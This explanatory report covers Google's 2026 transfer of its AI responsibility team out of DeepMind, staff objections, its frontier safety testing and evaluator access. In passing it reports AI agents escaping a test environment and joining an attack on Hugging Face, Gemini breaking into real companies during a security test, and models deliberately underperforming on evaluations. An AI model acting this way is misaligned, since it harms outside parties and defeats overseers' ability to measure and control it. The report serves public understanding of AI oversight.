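# Staff concerns about Google moving its AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs

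## The team Google moved and the reorganisation around it

Google's AI responsibility team, led by Helen King, has about 90 people who assess the risks and social effects of the company's AI models. Until late summer 2026 it belonged to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, which develops the Gemini family of general-purpose AI models. In late August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would transfer the team in early September to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some team members feared that the move could weaken their independence and make it harder to see the developers' work. Google maintained that its safety programmes would not suffer.

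Erin Woo of the Journal had reviewed the internal email in which Google announced the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), an item of 27 August in an e-commerce newsletter. The Journal had also seen discussions on an internal message board, as the non-profit group Blueprint for Free Speech noted in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. On 28 August, the technology trade publication DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also put the team at 90 people and placed the transfer within a wider reorganisation in early September.

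Much of this coverage repeats the Journal, so its agreement on the figure of 90 adds little. Google's statement to the Journal that it was "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" is better confirmation, because it implies that the transfer was going ahead.

### What the team does

Part of the team's job is to test models for CBRN risk, the risk that a model helps someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. A model trained on a lot of chemistry and biology can help a student understand a failed experiment, but it might help a poisoner in the same way. Someone has to find out how much it would help a poisoner before the public gets the model.

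This is done with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or what it tends to do. The two can differ. A model may be able to answer a dangerous question but refuse nearly every time someone asks it, so an evaluator who looked only at refusals would miss the capability. The danger in that case depends on how easily a determined user can get round the refusal.

The team also studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically. This requires measuring changes in people, which may take weeks to appear and may have other causes, so the work is more like social science than a test with an answer key. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of memos to staff from August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis put the Gemini app's audience at more than 950 million users a month. An effect that harmed one in ten thousand of those users would harm some 95,000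 people.

Google DeepMind's undated careers page, *Flexible collaboration*, describes the lab's "Responsibility & Safety" staff as policy experts, philosophers and researchers who test its systems and work with universities and civil society groups. That heading may well cover more people than King's 90, but it suggests that the team already included policy specialists as well as people who run tests.

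What such a team can discover depends on its access to the model, its safeguards, computing power, documents and the people who build it. Others can trust its findings more if it is independent, meaning free to choose questions, reach findings and report them without pressure from people the findings could hurt. A team could have plenty of access and independence and still be unable to change anything. Oversight involves checking a developer's conduct with some power to have it corrected. For example, someone who finds that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent may only be able to write a memo about it, which is evaluation. If that person can also delay the launch until the developers repair the safeguard, the company has some internal oversight. How much of that power King's team had depends on Google's release process.

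### Google DeepMind and global affairs

DeepMind was an independent London company until Google bought it in 2014. It now does long-range research and also builds and improves Gemini. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs it. Google's *Featured authors*, a list of company executives, gives his titles as senior vice president of Google DeepMind and chief AI architect of Google. The list also names Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it until August 2026, as the lab's chair, and Kent Walker as president of global affairs for Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

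News reports generally describe global affairs as Google's lobbying and public policy arm. Google's *Kent Walker*, the company's profile of the division's head, likewise says he oversees its engagement with governments around the world. GASA's *Kent Walker*, a speaker biography for an anti-scam conference, lists wider responsibilities: content policy, government and regulatory affairs, and legal, risk and compliance matters. The division therefore includes both staff who put Google's case to governments and staff who are supposed to notice when Google is about to break a rule. The effect of moving the responsibility team there depends a good deal on which of these groups it ends up working with.

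Walker also has experience in AI policy. He joined Google in 2006 and has led its advocacy on competition, copyright and privacy. According to GASA, he also oversaw the writing of the company's AI Principles in 2018 and then became chair of its AI Responsibility Council. His experience is in law and policy, though, and drafting principles is quite different from running weapons-related tests on an unreleased model.

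DeepMind had its own policy operation, which also combined policy with safety. *Tom Lue*, an undated biography on Stanford's website, describes Lue as DeepMind's vice president of "Frontier AI Global Affairs", with legal, public policy and frontier AI safety and governance teams under him. Because it is undated, the biography is better evidence of how the lab once arranged these functions than of who runs them today, and it does not place King's team under Lue. But at least some of DeepMind's safety governance already shared an executive with its lawyers and policy staff before the August 2026 move. Those lawyers and policy staff worked for the lab, however, while Walker's work for the whole company, whose interests include search, advertising and cloud computing.

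### The reorganisation of August 2026

News of the transfer broke about three weeks after Google changed DeepMind's leadership. On 5 August 2026 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. In a separate note, Hassabis wrote that he was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" and would advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders from London.

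Kavukcuoglu had been the lab's chief technology officer and had worked there for 13 years. Pichai and Hassabis both presented him as the natural successor. Pichai said Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, and would report to Pichai. Neither man mentioned the responsibility team, so staff had no public sign on 5 August that Google would move it. The omission has little significance in itself, since a leadership announcement doesn't need to list every group of 90 people.

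On the same day, Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving to start a company with several colleagues. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) presented both changes in the context of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. A Google spokesperson said the two were unconnected.

Nobody took over the title of chief executive. Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* that some employees saw this as a further loss of influence for a once-independent unit. Three DeepMind engineers expressed a similar view to Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) quotes one of them calling the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" towards absorption into the rest of Google. Another said the company had been moving reporting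 lines away from Hassabis for some time.

Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters, and Hassabis works in London. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) described Google as concentrating its AI leadership in California. Google disputes this. Its spokesperson told Nolan that much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

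Google probably pulled the lab closer because it was behind. In May 2026 it presented Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next large model, and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still in testing at the start of August. In one week in June, Google also lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan said that when something at Google underperforms, the company's answer is "to just do a huge reorg". Google did not attribute the change of leadership to the delays, and Pichai's memo presented Hassabis's new role as something the two men had long discussed. But Pichai also wrote in the memo that the company had to "accelerate all this work", and he described Kavukcuoglu's job mostly as building and shipping Gemini.

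Besides the responsibility team, Google moved human resources and policy functions from DeepMind to the central company. Blueprint for Free Speech describes the team's transfer as part of this broader integration. These other moves count against the idea that Google singled out its risk assessors. A company that wants one lab to concentrate on models tends to centralise whatever it regards as a shared service, and Google evidently regarded responsibility work as one.

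The team is an odd fit for global affairs. Personnel administration can serve a lab from almost anywhere in a company, but testing an unreleased model for CBRN risk means working on it while the lab is still changing it. Google gave a similar reason in *Building for our AI future* in 2024, when it moved responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

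The reorganisation also changes who can settle disputes between the evaluators on King's team and the developers of Gemini. When the team was part of DeepMind, the head of the lab could settle them because he was responsible for both groups. Kavukcuoglu now answers directly to Pichai and the team sits outside his division, so Pichai is the first executive with authority over both sides. This might help the evaluators, who no longer work for the person who has to ship the model. It could equally leave small disputes unsettled, because few people want to take them to the chief executive of Google.

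The timing made all of this more pressing. Google was still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro in August and had already begun training Gemini 4, so the people who test its models for some of the most serious risks were due to change divisions while two major models were in development. The lab also had a new head, whose brief was to move fast.

### The safety teams that reportedly stayed

Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that the safety teams that work on model behaviour, privacy and security were to remain in DeepMind. The article is an automated news summary with no named author, so this list of teams is less certain than the size or destination of the team that moved.

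There is better evidence for the general point that some safety work stayed at DeepMind. According to Nolan, the researcher Alex Turner spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team before he resigned in June 2026. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that some members of the responsibility team asked to move to research groups that were staying in the lab, and that Google refused. In its statement to the Journal, Google also referred to "many teams across Google" that work on safety and responsibility.

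If the list is right, Google has split its safety work between two divisions. Specialists in model behaviour, who typically study whether a model follows instructions, deceives its users or pursues aims nobody gave it, remain in the same division as the people who train Gemini. Privacy and security specialists also remain there. The evaluators who test whether Gemini could help someone build a weapon, and the researchers who study how long conversations with it affect people's minds, now have to work with those developers from another division.

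## What staff objected to and how Google replied

The objections to the transfer came from members of the AI responsibility team. None has come forward by name, and it is unclear how many of the team's 90 members shared the worry, since Blueprint for Free Speech, which supports whistleblowers, refers only to "some" of them. According to Shopifreaks, they also took their objections to managers.

No named critic from outside Google is known, so the case against the transfer rests on people who know the work first-hand but also have a personal stake in which part of the company they work in. Unlike anyone outside the company, they know which meetings they attended and which developers answered their questions. But they were also about to leave a famous research lab for a corporate department, which many researchers would dislike even if it didn't affect safety.

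### How the objections became public

Nearly everything known about the dispute comes from Erin Woo's story in The Wall Street Journal. The internal email she reviewed is good evidence that Google planned the move, but not of how staff felt about it. The message board discussions are more useful for that, because people wrote them for colleagues, not a reporter. But employees who are happy with a reorganisation seldom post about it, so a worried minority can look like a whole team. Woo evidently had human sources too, since Blueprint for Free Speech says the Journal "was told" what the team's duties included.

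The business news site Quartz then relayed the story, and the Russian technology site iXBT published a version on 30 August. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), the iXBT article, credits Quartz for the date of the transfer and lists another website, Let's Data Science, as the source. Blueprint for Free Speech, Shopifreaks and iXBT all paraphrase the staff instead of quoting them, so small differences in wording between versions may not reflect anything the staff said.

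On 12 August, two weeks before the Journal's article, Reuters published *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), which described a meeting of the whole lab six days earlier. Two people told Cai that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had announced at the meeting that several "nontechnical teams" would leave DeepMind for the corporate reporting structure. Cai did not name the responsibility team, so his article corroborates the general plan but not the team's complaints about it. If Google did count the team as nontechnical, the label fit its CBRN testing poorly.

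Most of the staff had learned of the change in leadership only as it became public, Cai reports. At the same meeting, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu assured them that day-to-day work at the lab would stay the same, but also told them that some teams were leaving. Google declined to answer Cai's questions about DeepMind's structure and the concerns of its staff.

Employees outside the responsibility team were uneasy too. A DeepMind engineer whom Fortune (2026) quoted in early August said that "a lot of people are quite upset" at losing Hassabis as head of the lab and some of its separation from Alphabet. Cai found similar anxiety among researchers whose leaders had just left and who had been unusually free to work on things other than training Gemini. This makes it more believable that the responsibility team's members were unhappy, but their motives are harder to judge, because some of them may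 have been as upset about the changes at DeepMind as they were worried about tests.

Google's reply, as Blueprint for Free Speech relays it, doesn't dispute the basic facts of the Journal's story.

### The three concerns

One concern, according to Blueprint for Free Speech, was that staff would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which could keep them from asking the right research questions. Evaluators can have a finished model and still not know what to test it for. Suppose the developers train a new version of Gemini on laboratory procedures to make it more useful to biologists. Evaluators who hear about this months before the release have time to design a test of whether the training also helps a person grow a dangerous pathogen. Without that notice, they will probably run the tests that worked on the previous version when they receive the model with a launch date already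 set.

The same problem affects the team's research on how chatbots influence people. If developers make Gemini warmer and more talkative, researchers who know about the change can compare users before and after it. Otherwise, they might attribute the extra time people spend with the chatbot to the school holidays. How much of this knowledge a team loses when it changes divisions depends on which information and colleagues it still has access to.

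Staff also feared that their research would become less independent. The retellings don't specify who they thought would interfere, or how. Daily News, the automated summary, connects the fear to the new department's policy focus, which is the most natural reading. If the team found that long conversations with Gemini leave some teenagers more isolated, the finding would be awkward for the people who build Gemini. In global affairs, it would also be awkward for colleagues who may be telling legislators that same month that the product is safe for teenagers. Instead of suppressing the study, a manager could delay it until after the legislators' hearing by asking for another round of review.

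The team was not fully independent at DeepMind, which also wants Gemini to succeed. The objection holds only if global affairs would put more pressure on the team than DeepMind did, or a more harmful kind.

The remaining concern was that the team would become worse at detecting threats, which could follow from either of the others. An evaluator may miss a dangerous ability by asking the wrong question, or may find it but describe it too mildly under pressure. Even if staff are right about the loss of access, they could be wrong about this if existing tests still catch the most serious dangers.

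DIGITIMES describes the threats more specifically, as "cybersecurity threats in new models". Other accounts of the team's work list CBRN testing and research on users but don't mention hacking, and Daily News reports that the security teams are staying in DeepMind. The responsibility team may have had cybersecurity duties that the other accounts left out, or DIGITIMES may have read more into the word "threats" than the staff intended. The cybersecurity concern is therefore the least certain part of the objections.

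Blueprint for Free Speech discussed the transfer alongside recent cases in which models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into other companies' servers. OpenAI had just published a technical report on the best known case, in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, built an unauthorised message board and shared a way out of their closed test environment. About 700 of them then joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It shows that a developer can fail to foresee how its own models will behave, though it is not evidence about Google's reorganisation.

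### The refused transfers

Some members of the team asked to move to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech attributes the requests to alarm about the transfer, while Shopifreaks reports the refusals without explaining why staff asked to move. Neither reports how many people asked, what their jobs were or why Google refused.

A request like this is better evidence of worry than a post on a message board, because the employee has to tell a manager that they would rather leave the team, and then keep working there if the answer is no. Still, a researcher might want to stay in DeepMind for the colleagues, the lab's standing or the chance to do other research. Without knowing what the applicants wrote, it is hard to say how many were acting on fears about safety.

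Google may have refused for an innocent reason, to keep the team at full strength when it moved to global affairs. The people most likely to get into a research group were presumably those with the most technical skill. By letting them stay behind, Google would have caused the decline that staff feared, because the team would have had a larger share of policy specialists and fewer people able to test a model.

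But refusing a transfer doesn't stop anyone from resigning. Daily News reports fears that people would leave, after several prominent AI researchers recently left Google. Losing a few could matter a good deal in a team of 90, because specialists in biological weapons who can also test language models are scarce. If Google replaced one with a policy analyst, the team would stay the same size but lose some of that expertise.

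### Google's answers

King addressed the team's worries in an email. According to Darth Sahara, she wrote that the focus of the work would not change and that the team would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing infrastructure and its existing staffing level. She added that publishing research outside the company would remain important and be supported. Daily News also reports that the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources.

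Speaking more generally, a Google spokesperson told the Journal that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

| Staff concern | Google's answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less sight of the Gemini developers' work | The team keeps its access to DeepMind, computing and staffing (King) | Specific on computing and staffing, general on the developers' work |
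| Less independent research | The focus stays the same, and external publication will have support (King) | General |
| Weaker detection of threats | Closer responsibility teams will be better able to inform safety (spokesperson) | A general prediction, with no promise attached |
| Refused requests to stay in DeepMind | No known public answer | None |

King's most specific assurances are about things Google can count, such as computing. Computing matters because a thorough evaluation may involve putting thousands of questions to a model and repeating them each time the developers change it. Cai reports that the lab and Google's cloud division had been at odds over the company's limited supply of AI chips, and that shortages had held back even Gemini's coding abilities. The scarcity makes a promise of computing more meaningful, but also harder to keep.

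King also can't keep this promise alone. She can decide what her team works on, at least while her new superiors agree, but the chips and the developers belong to DeepMind, where Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions, a Google spokesperson told Cai. When a model is late and an evaluator wants a week of computing time or an afternoon with a senior engineer, somebody at DeepMind has to agree. King's email would be more reassuring if Kavukcuoglu had made the same commitment, but there is no public sign that he has.

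"Access to DeepMind" is also vague. It could mean that evaluators can still read the developers' internal documents, attend their meetings and try early versions of a model, or just that they can log in to the systems they need for their tests. Only the broader access would resolve the staff's worry about asking the right questions.

The assurances on independence don't cover who makes the decisions. The team could keep its focus on chatbots and mental health while someone else chooses its studies for next year. Support for publication is welcome because published findings are hard to suppress. But King's reported remarks don't specify who reviews a paper before publication, whether global affairs can delay it, or what happens when the results embarrass the company. A specific answer would have been a rule that lets policy staff correct factual errors in a paper but not block it.

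The spokesperson's argument about threats has some merit as a case for the new structure. Staff who deal with abuse of Google's products may see how people try to misuse a chatbot, and an evaluator could turn those attempts into tests for the next model. Some of the relevant colleagues already worked outside DeepMind, because Google announced in 2024 that it was moving other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety team and investing in AI testing there. The spokesperson did not say which teams would now be closer together.

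The spokesperson talked about the distance between responsibility teams, which doesn't address the staff's worry about their distance from the people who build Gemini. The move could easily bring the responsibility teams closer together and still put the staff further from Gemini's developers. "Inform" is also a modest word, and Google gave no indication that the evaluators would gain any power to delay a release.

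No known published document binds Google to any of these promises. King made hers in an internal email, and Google could reverse them in a later one without anyone outside the company finding out. In an account of its responsibility work published before the transfer, Google (2026) wrote that experts review its AI launches and that it evaluates a wide range of risks beforehand. Google could continue to do both with reviewers in any division, whether they had more or less access than King's team had in DeepMind.

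No later report on the team has come to light, so it is not publicly known whether Google has kept its promises since September. Publication is the easiest to follow from outside because papers carry names and dates, but a drop would take months to show and might have a cause unrelated to the move. Computing time, staffing and access to developers are visible mainly to the team, whose members can't speak freely about confidential work.

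## How Google tests its models for dangerous abilities

Staff feared that they would become worse at detecting threats. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its published policy for finding and responding to severe risks in its most advanced models, gives the clearest account of what detection involves. Google published the first version in May 2024 and the latest known one, version 3.1, in April 2026. Under this policy, evaluators try to work out how close a model is to having a dangerous ability, instead of waiting to catch it helping a criminal. Ideally, they do this while there is still time to add safeguards.

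### Choosing a risk and setting a threshold

Google concentrates on four areas of risk. Three involve misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means using a persuasive model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The fourth covers models that greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control.

For each area, Google works through the ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities it would need. Those abilities define a critical capability level, at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, compared with having no generative AI, to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April, Google also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds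 for significant but not severe harm.

The framework's definitions set no numerical thresholds, such as how many injuries make harm severe or how much faster an attacker would have to work, so someone has to turn them into tests that a model can pass or fail. The staff's worry about asking the right questions applies most directly to this step.

Much of the responsibility team's research on users covers risks for which Google's framework sets no threshold. The manipulation level, which Google calls exploratory, concerns large-scale harm in "high stakes contexts". A chatbot that made lonely people slightly lonelier would fall far short of that level. Google leaves such risks to its wider responsibility practices, so this research could decline unnoticed even if the company followed the framework perfectly.

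### Following one CBRN result

Suppose Google is developing a new Gemini model and wants to know whether it could help someone with modest resources carry out a biological attack. Experts prepare tests based on their scenarios. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical capability level. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 out of 100, though in practice it may also depend on expert judgement.

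An early version of the model scores 40, which is no reason to stop work. Google checks successive versions during development, typically after a round of post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model answers and behaves. For these checks, Google looks at the model's size and its results on general benchmarks, and may also run quick, automated versions of the tests for dangerous abilities.

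Evaluators carry out a full assessment before the model's first release outside Google. Google's policy is to test for the worst the model can do by giving it extra software and more computing time for each answer. With that help, our imaginary model scores 65. A real attacker would use the same help, so 65 is the more realistic result. But an evaluator who didn't know how to get the best out of the model could have stopped at 40 and reported no cause for concern. The developers are the people most likely to know how, so it matters whether the evaluators can still talk to them.

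The model has passed the alert threshold, but it hasn't necessarily reached the critical capability level. Google asks its own experts, and outside ones if needed, to judge how close it is. They may find that the model recites textbook material well but fails at the practical steps where most would-be attackers also fail. If they decide that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google can change the alert threshold.

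That is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, because a warning that every new model sets off is useless. But pressure at this point could do a lot of harm without anyone breaking a rule. The same result of 65 could lead to months of work on safeguards or to a higher threshold, depending on what the experts conclude.

Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The model reached the alert threshold for cyberattack abilities but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms and policies.

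If the experts decide that our imaginary model has reached the critical CBRN level, Google has to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. It also has to make the released model hard to misuse, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests, watching for suspicious use and closing accounts. Testers then try to get around these measures. Google also prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument, which reviewers can check, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

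The level of risk Google accepts depends partly on other companies. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single company, but two companies could each use it to justify following the other. Google also acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation". Because so much is left to judgement, it matters who makes the assessments and whom they work for.

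### Who decides on a release

Google can publicly release a model that has reached one of these thresholds only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but the framework doesn't identify that function. Its one-paragraph section on governance refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating disputes. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis that approved of most of the April changes, called the section "thin" and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

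Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, specifies that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while other reviews cover the applications that Google builds with those models. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. The council makes recommendations about long-term risks and opportunities, including technical safety, but Google doesn't describe it as approving individual models.

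King also co-chaired DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. Google left the council out of its February description of governance forums, so its role in recent releases is uncertain. If the council still influenced those releases, King could take her team's findings directly to the decision-makers, and losing her seat might matter more than the move to another division.

It is not publicly clear whether she lost it, or whether the membership of the other two bodies changed after the transfer. Google's February account lists no individual members of either. DeepMind's change of leadership in August probably also altered some of these bodies, so the responsibility team's move probably doesn't account for every new member.

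The Launch Review forum belongs to DeepMind. If Google has kept that arrangement, the lab that builds Gemini also approves its release, and evaluators in global affairs have to present their evidence to a body in another division. King might have a vote there or only send a report, and her team would have some oversight only if she has a vote.

### Whether the team ran the "assurance" tests

Google publishes model cards, such as the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), with basic information about a model's limitations, safeguards and safety performance. Earlier Gemini cards distinguished two kinds of testing. Developers ran tests throughout training to improve the model, while a group outside the development team ran "assurance" tests to check it. The separation is useful because developers who adjust a model until it passes their own tests may have fixed only its answers to those tests.

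The current framework doesn't make this distinction. Google writes that it has "clearly defined and allocated" responsibility for assessing risks, but it doesn't name the teams. It's therefore unclear from the framework whether King's team was the assurance group, ran only some of the assurance tests or did a different job.

The team's CBRN duties make it plausible that it has some role in assurance, but Google has other testers too. Its Content Adversarial Red Team imitates malicious users to find problems that standard tests miss, and completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. A separate AI Red Team simulates attackers trying to break into AI systems, as Google (2025) explained in a submission to an OECD scheme for monitoring AI companies.

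How worrying the transfer is depends partly on which kind of work King's team did. If the team ran assurance tests, it was already meant to keep some distance from the developers, and working in a different division could help it do so. It would lose more from the move if it helped developers find problems during training. The team may well have done some of both.

### Gemini safety reports before and after the transfer

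If the transfer weakened Google's testing, its safety reports might eventually show it. The fullest known report from before the transfer is Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November 2025 with the launch of Gemini 3. The first major report after the transfer is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October 2026.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September. Google at first gave only a limited group access because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The model became available to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a summary of the safety work, came out the same day.

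| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2025 | Limited on 30 September 2026, general on 13 October |
| Safety report | November 2025 | October 2026 |
| Misuse risks covered | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | The same three |
| Other severe risks covered | AI research, with an exploratory approach to misalignment | AI research and loss of control, with a separate alignment assessment |
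| Outside testing | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others | Sections on outside testing for all three misuse risks |

Argon's report runs to more than 90 pages, about a dozen of them on CBRN risk. It assesses the model against both the critical and tracked CBRN levels. It also considers whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make a low score falsely reassuring. Google found that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research as a whole, although parts of the work were becoming automated.

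Coverage, at least, shows no sign of a decline. But in April, between the two reports, Google changed the framework by adding the tracked CBRN level and combining misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend) with AI research in one risk area. Those changes explain at least some of the wider coverage, and Google made them while King's team was still at DeepMind. They also make results harder to compare, because Google used a different set of thresholds in 2025.

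The Argon report is also early and rather weak evidence of how the transfer affected testing. Google had already begun training Gemini 4 by August, so evaluators probably designed many of the tests, and may have run some, before they changed divisions. If they did lose touch with the developers in September, the effect would be more likely to appear in a model that Google started planning afterwards. The report's length isn't much help either, since a long report can still omit an important scenario.

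King, Four Flynn and Anca Dragan wrote Google's September 2025 announcement of version 3.0 of the framework, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A year later, Dragan signed the summary of Argon's safety work with Raluca Ada Popa, but King did not. This is a small clue that King's team may have lost some of its role in frontier safety, though Google may simply have chosen different authors for a blog post.

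Outside evaluators could catch something that Google's staff missed. According to Google, they design their own tests and report the results to the internal team and governance groups. Some have worked full-time and others only a day or two a week, so having several testers doesn't mean that each investigated deeply. Their access also limits what they can find.

Google was inconsistent about publishing safety reports long before the transfer. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Fortune (2025) reported that critics considered this a breach of commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. By May Google had published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which said a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Argon's report was prompt by comparison, though the limited group apparently received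 the model before the report came out.

Gemini 4 Carbon may be less reassuring, because no separate safety report for it is known, although one may exist. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the model on 28 October as Google's strongest, and Google made it generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

An innocent explanation could be that Carbon counts as a version of Argon. The framework treats versions that come mainly from the same original training run as one model. It requires Google to repeat the full assessment for a later version only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. But Kavukcuoglu promoted Carbon's "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities, which would be hard to reconcile with treating its cyber risk as unchanged. Google may also have repeated the assessment without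 publishing it. Whether the law requires publication is a separate question.

### When Gemini broke into real companies

In September 2026, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' computer systems in May during a test. The responsibility team moved more than three months after the break-ins, so the move can't have caused them. But they are evidence that a dangerous action can go unnoticed during a test of dangerous abilities.

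Irregular, a cybersecurity firm that tests AI models, was running a "capture the flag" exercise, in which Gemini tried to retrieve hidden information from a practice system. The fictional target company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had left internet access open by mistake. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one protected system and used credentials from a public repository to enter two others. The model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. It took no information, according to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

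There is no public account of how the break-ins were discovered or who noticed them first. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that all "relevant labs were notified in late July", which suggests that Irregular knew before Google did. The same faults in Irregular's testing had led to similar incidents with other companies' models, so it may have found the Gemini cases while looking into one of those. If Google first learned of the incidents in late July, it had gone about two months without knowing what its model had done.

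Google did not confirm the incidents publicly until 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google in its headline of keeping the matter quiet "for months". That is a little harsh if Irregular's dates are right, because Google would have known for about seven weeks. But Google had known since before the responsibility team moved, and by the time it confirmed the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed their own.

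Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with its testing partner on changes to the procedure. She didn't mention the responsibility team. That fits reports that Google's security specialists are separate from King's group, and gives no reason to think King's evaluators were supervising the exercise.

A model can get an impressive score on a test like this, and the score won't necessarily show that something went wrong. To notice the problem, someone has to review what the model did during the test, recognise that an address or a password belongs to a real business, and know what the model should have been able to reach. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left them with different expectations about internet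 access.

The misunderstanding was between separate companies, whereas King's team and Gemini's developers still work for the same one. The team should therefore find it easier to ask what a test environment contains, even from another division.

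## What evaluators need access to

The value of King's promise of continued access depends on the kind of access, because evaluators learn very different things by testing a finished model than by talking to the people who built it.

Much of the current debate about access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which examined the limits of outside audits. At the time, companies that let outsiders examine their leading models mostly gave them black-box access, so auditors could question a model and read its answers but see little else. White-box access lets auditors examine the model itself, including its weights and the calculations it makes while producing an answer. Grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access is information about how developers made the model and how people will use it, such as code,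 training data, documents and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues concluded that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much closer scrutiny than black-box access alone. They also wanted auditors to disclose what access they had so that others could interpret the results, since finding no problems is weak evidence if the auditor saw very little of the system.

Google had earlier taken nearly the opposite position. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, the company claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as checking its inputs and outputs, than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. A company has obvious reasons not to give a regulator its code, and King's staff are employees, not regulators. But they now need deep access to Gemini while working in the division that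 makes such arguments to governments.

### From the finished model to the people who built it

Querying a finished model shows only how it responds to the questions somebody thought to ask. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, ran into this limit in June when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on its capabilities, but the model did so well that METR would have needed more hard tasks to find one. METR judged the model to be roughly in line with past progress, partly because Anthropic had shared a little extra evidence.

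Evaluators still need to be able to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats query access as the minimum because queries provide concrete evidence about how a particular system behaves. For example, developers may have trained a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but an evaluator has to ask it some to find out whether it refuses.

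Evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards to test what it would otherwise refuse to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, unlike Irregular, which left it open by mistake when it tested Gemini.

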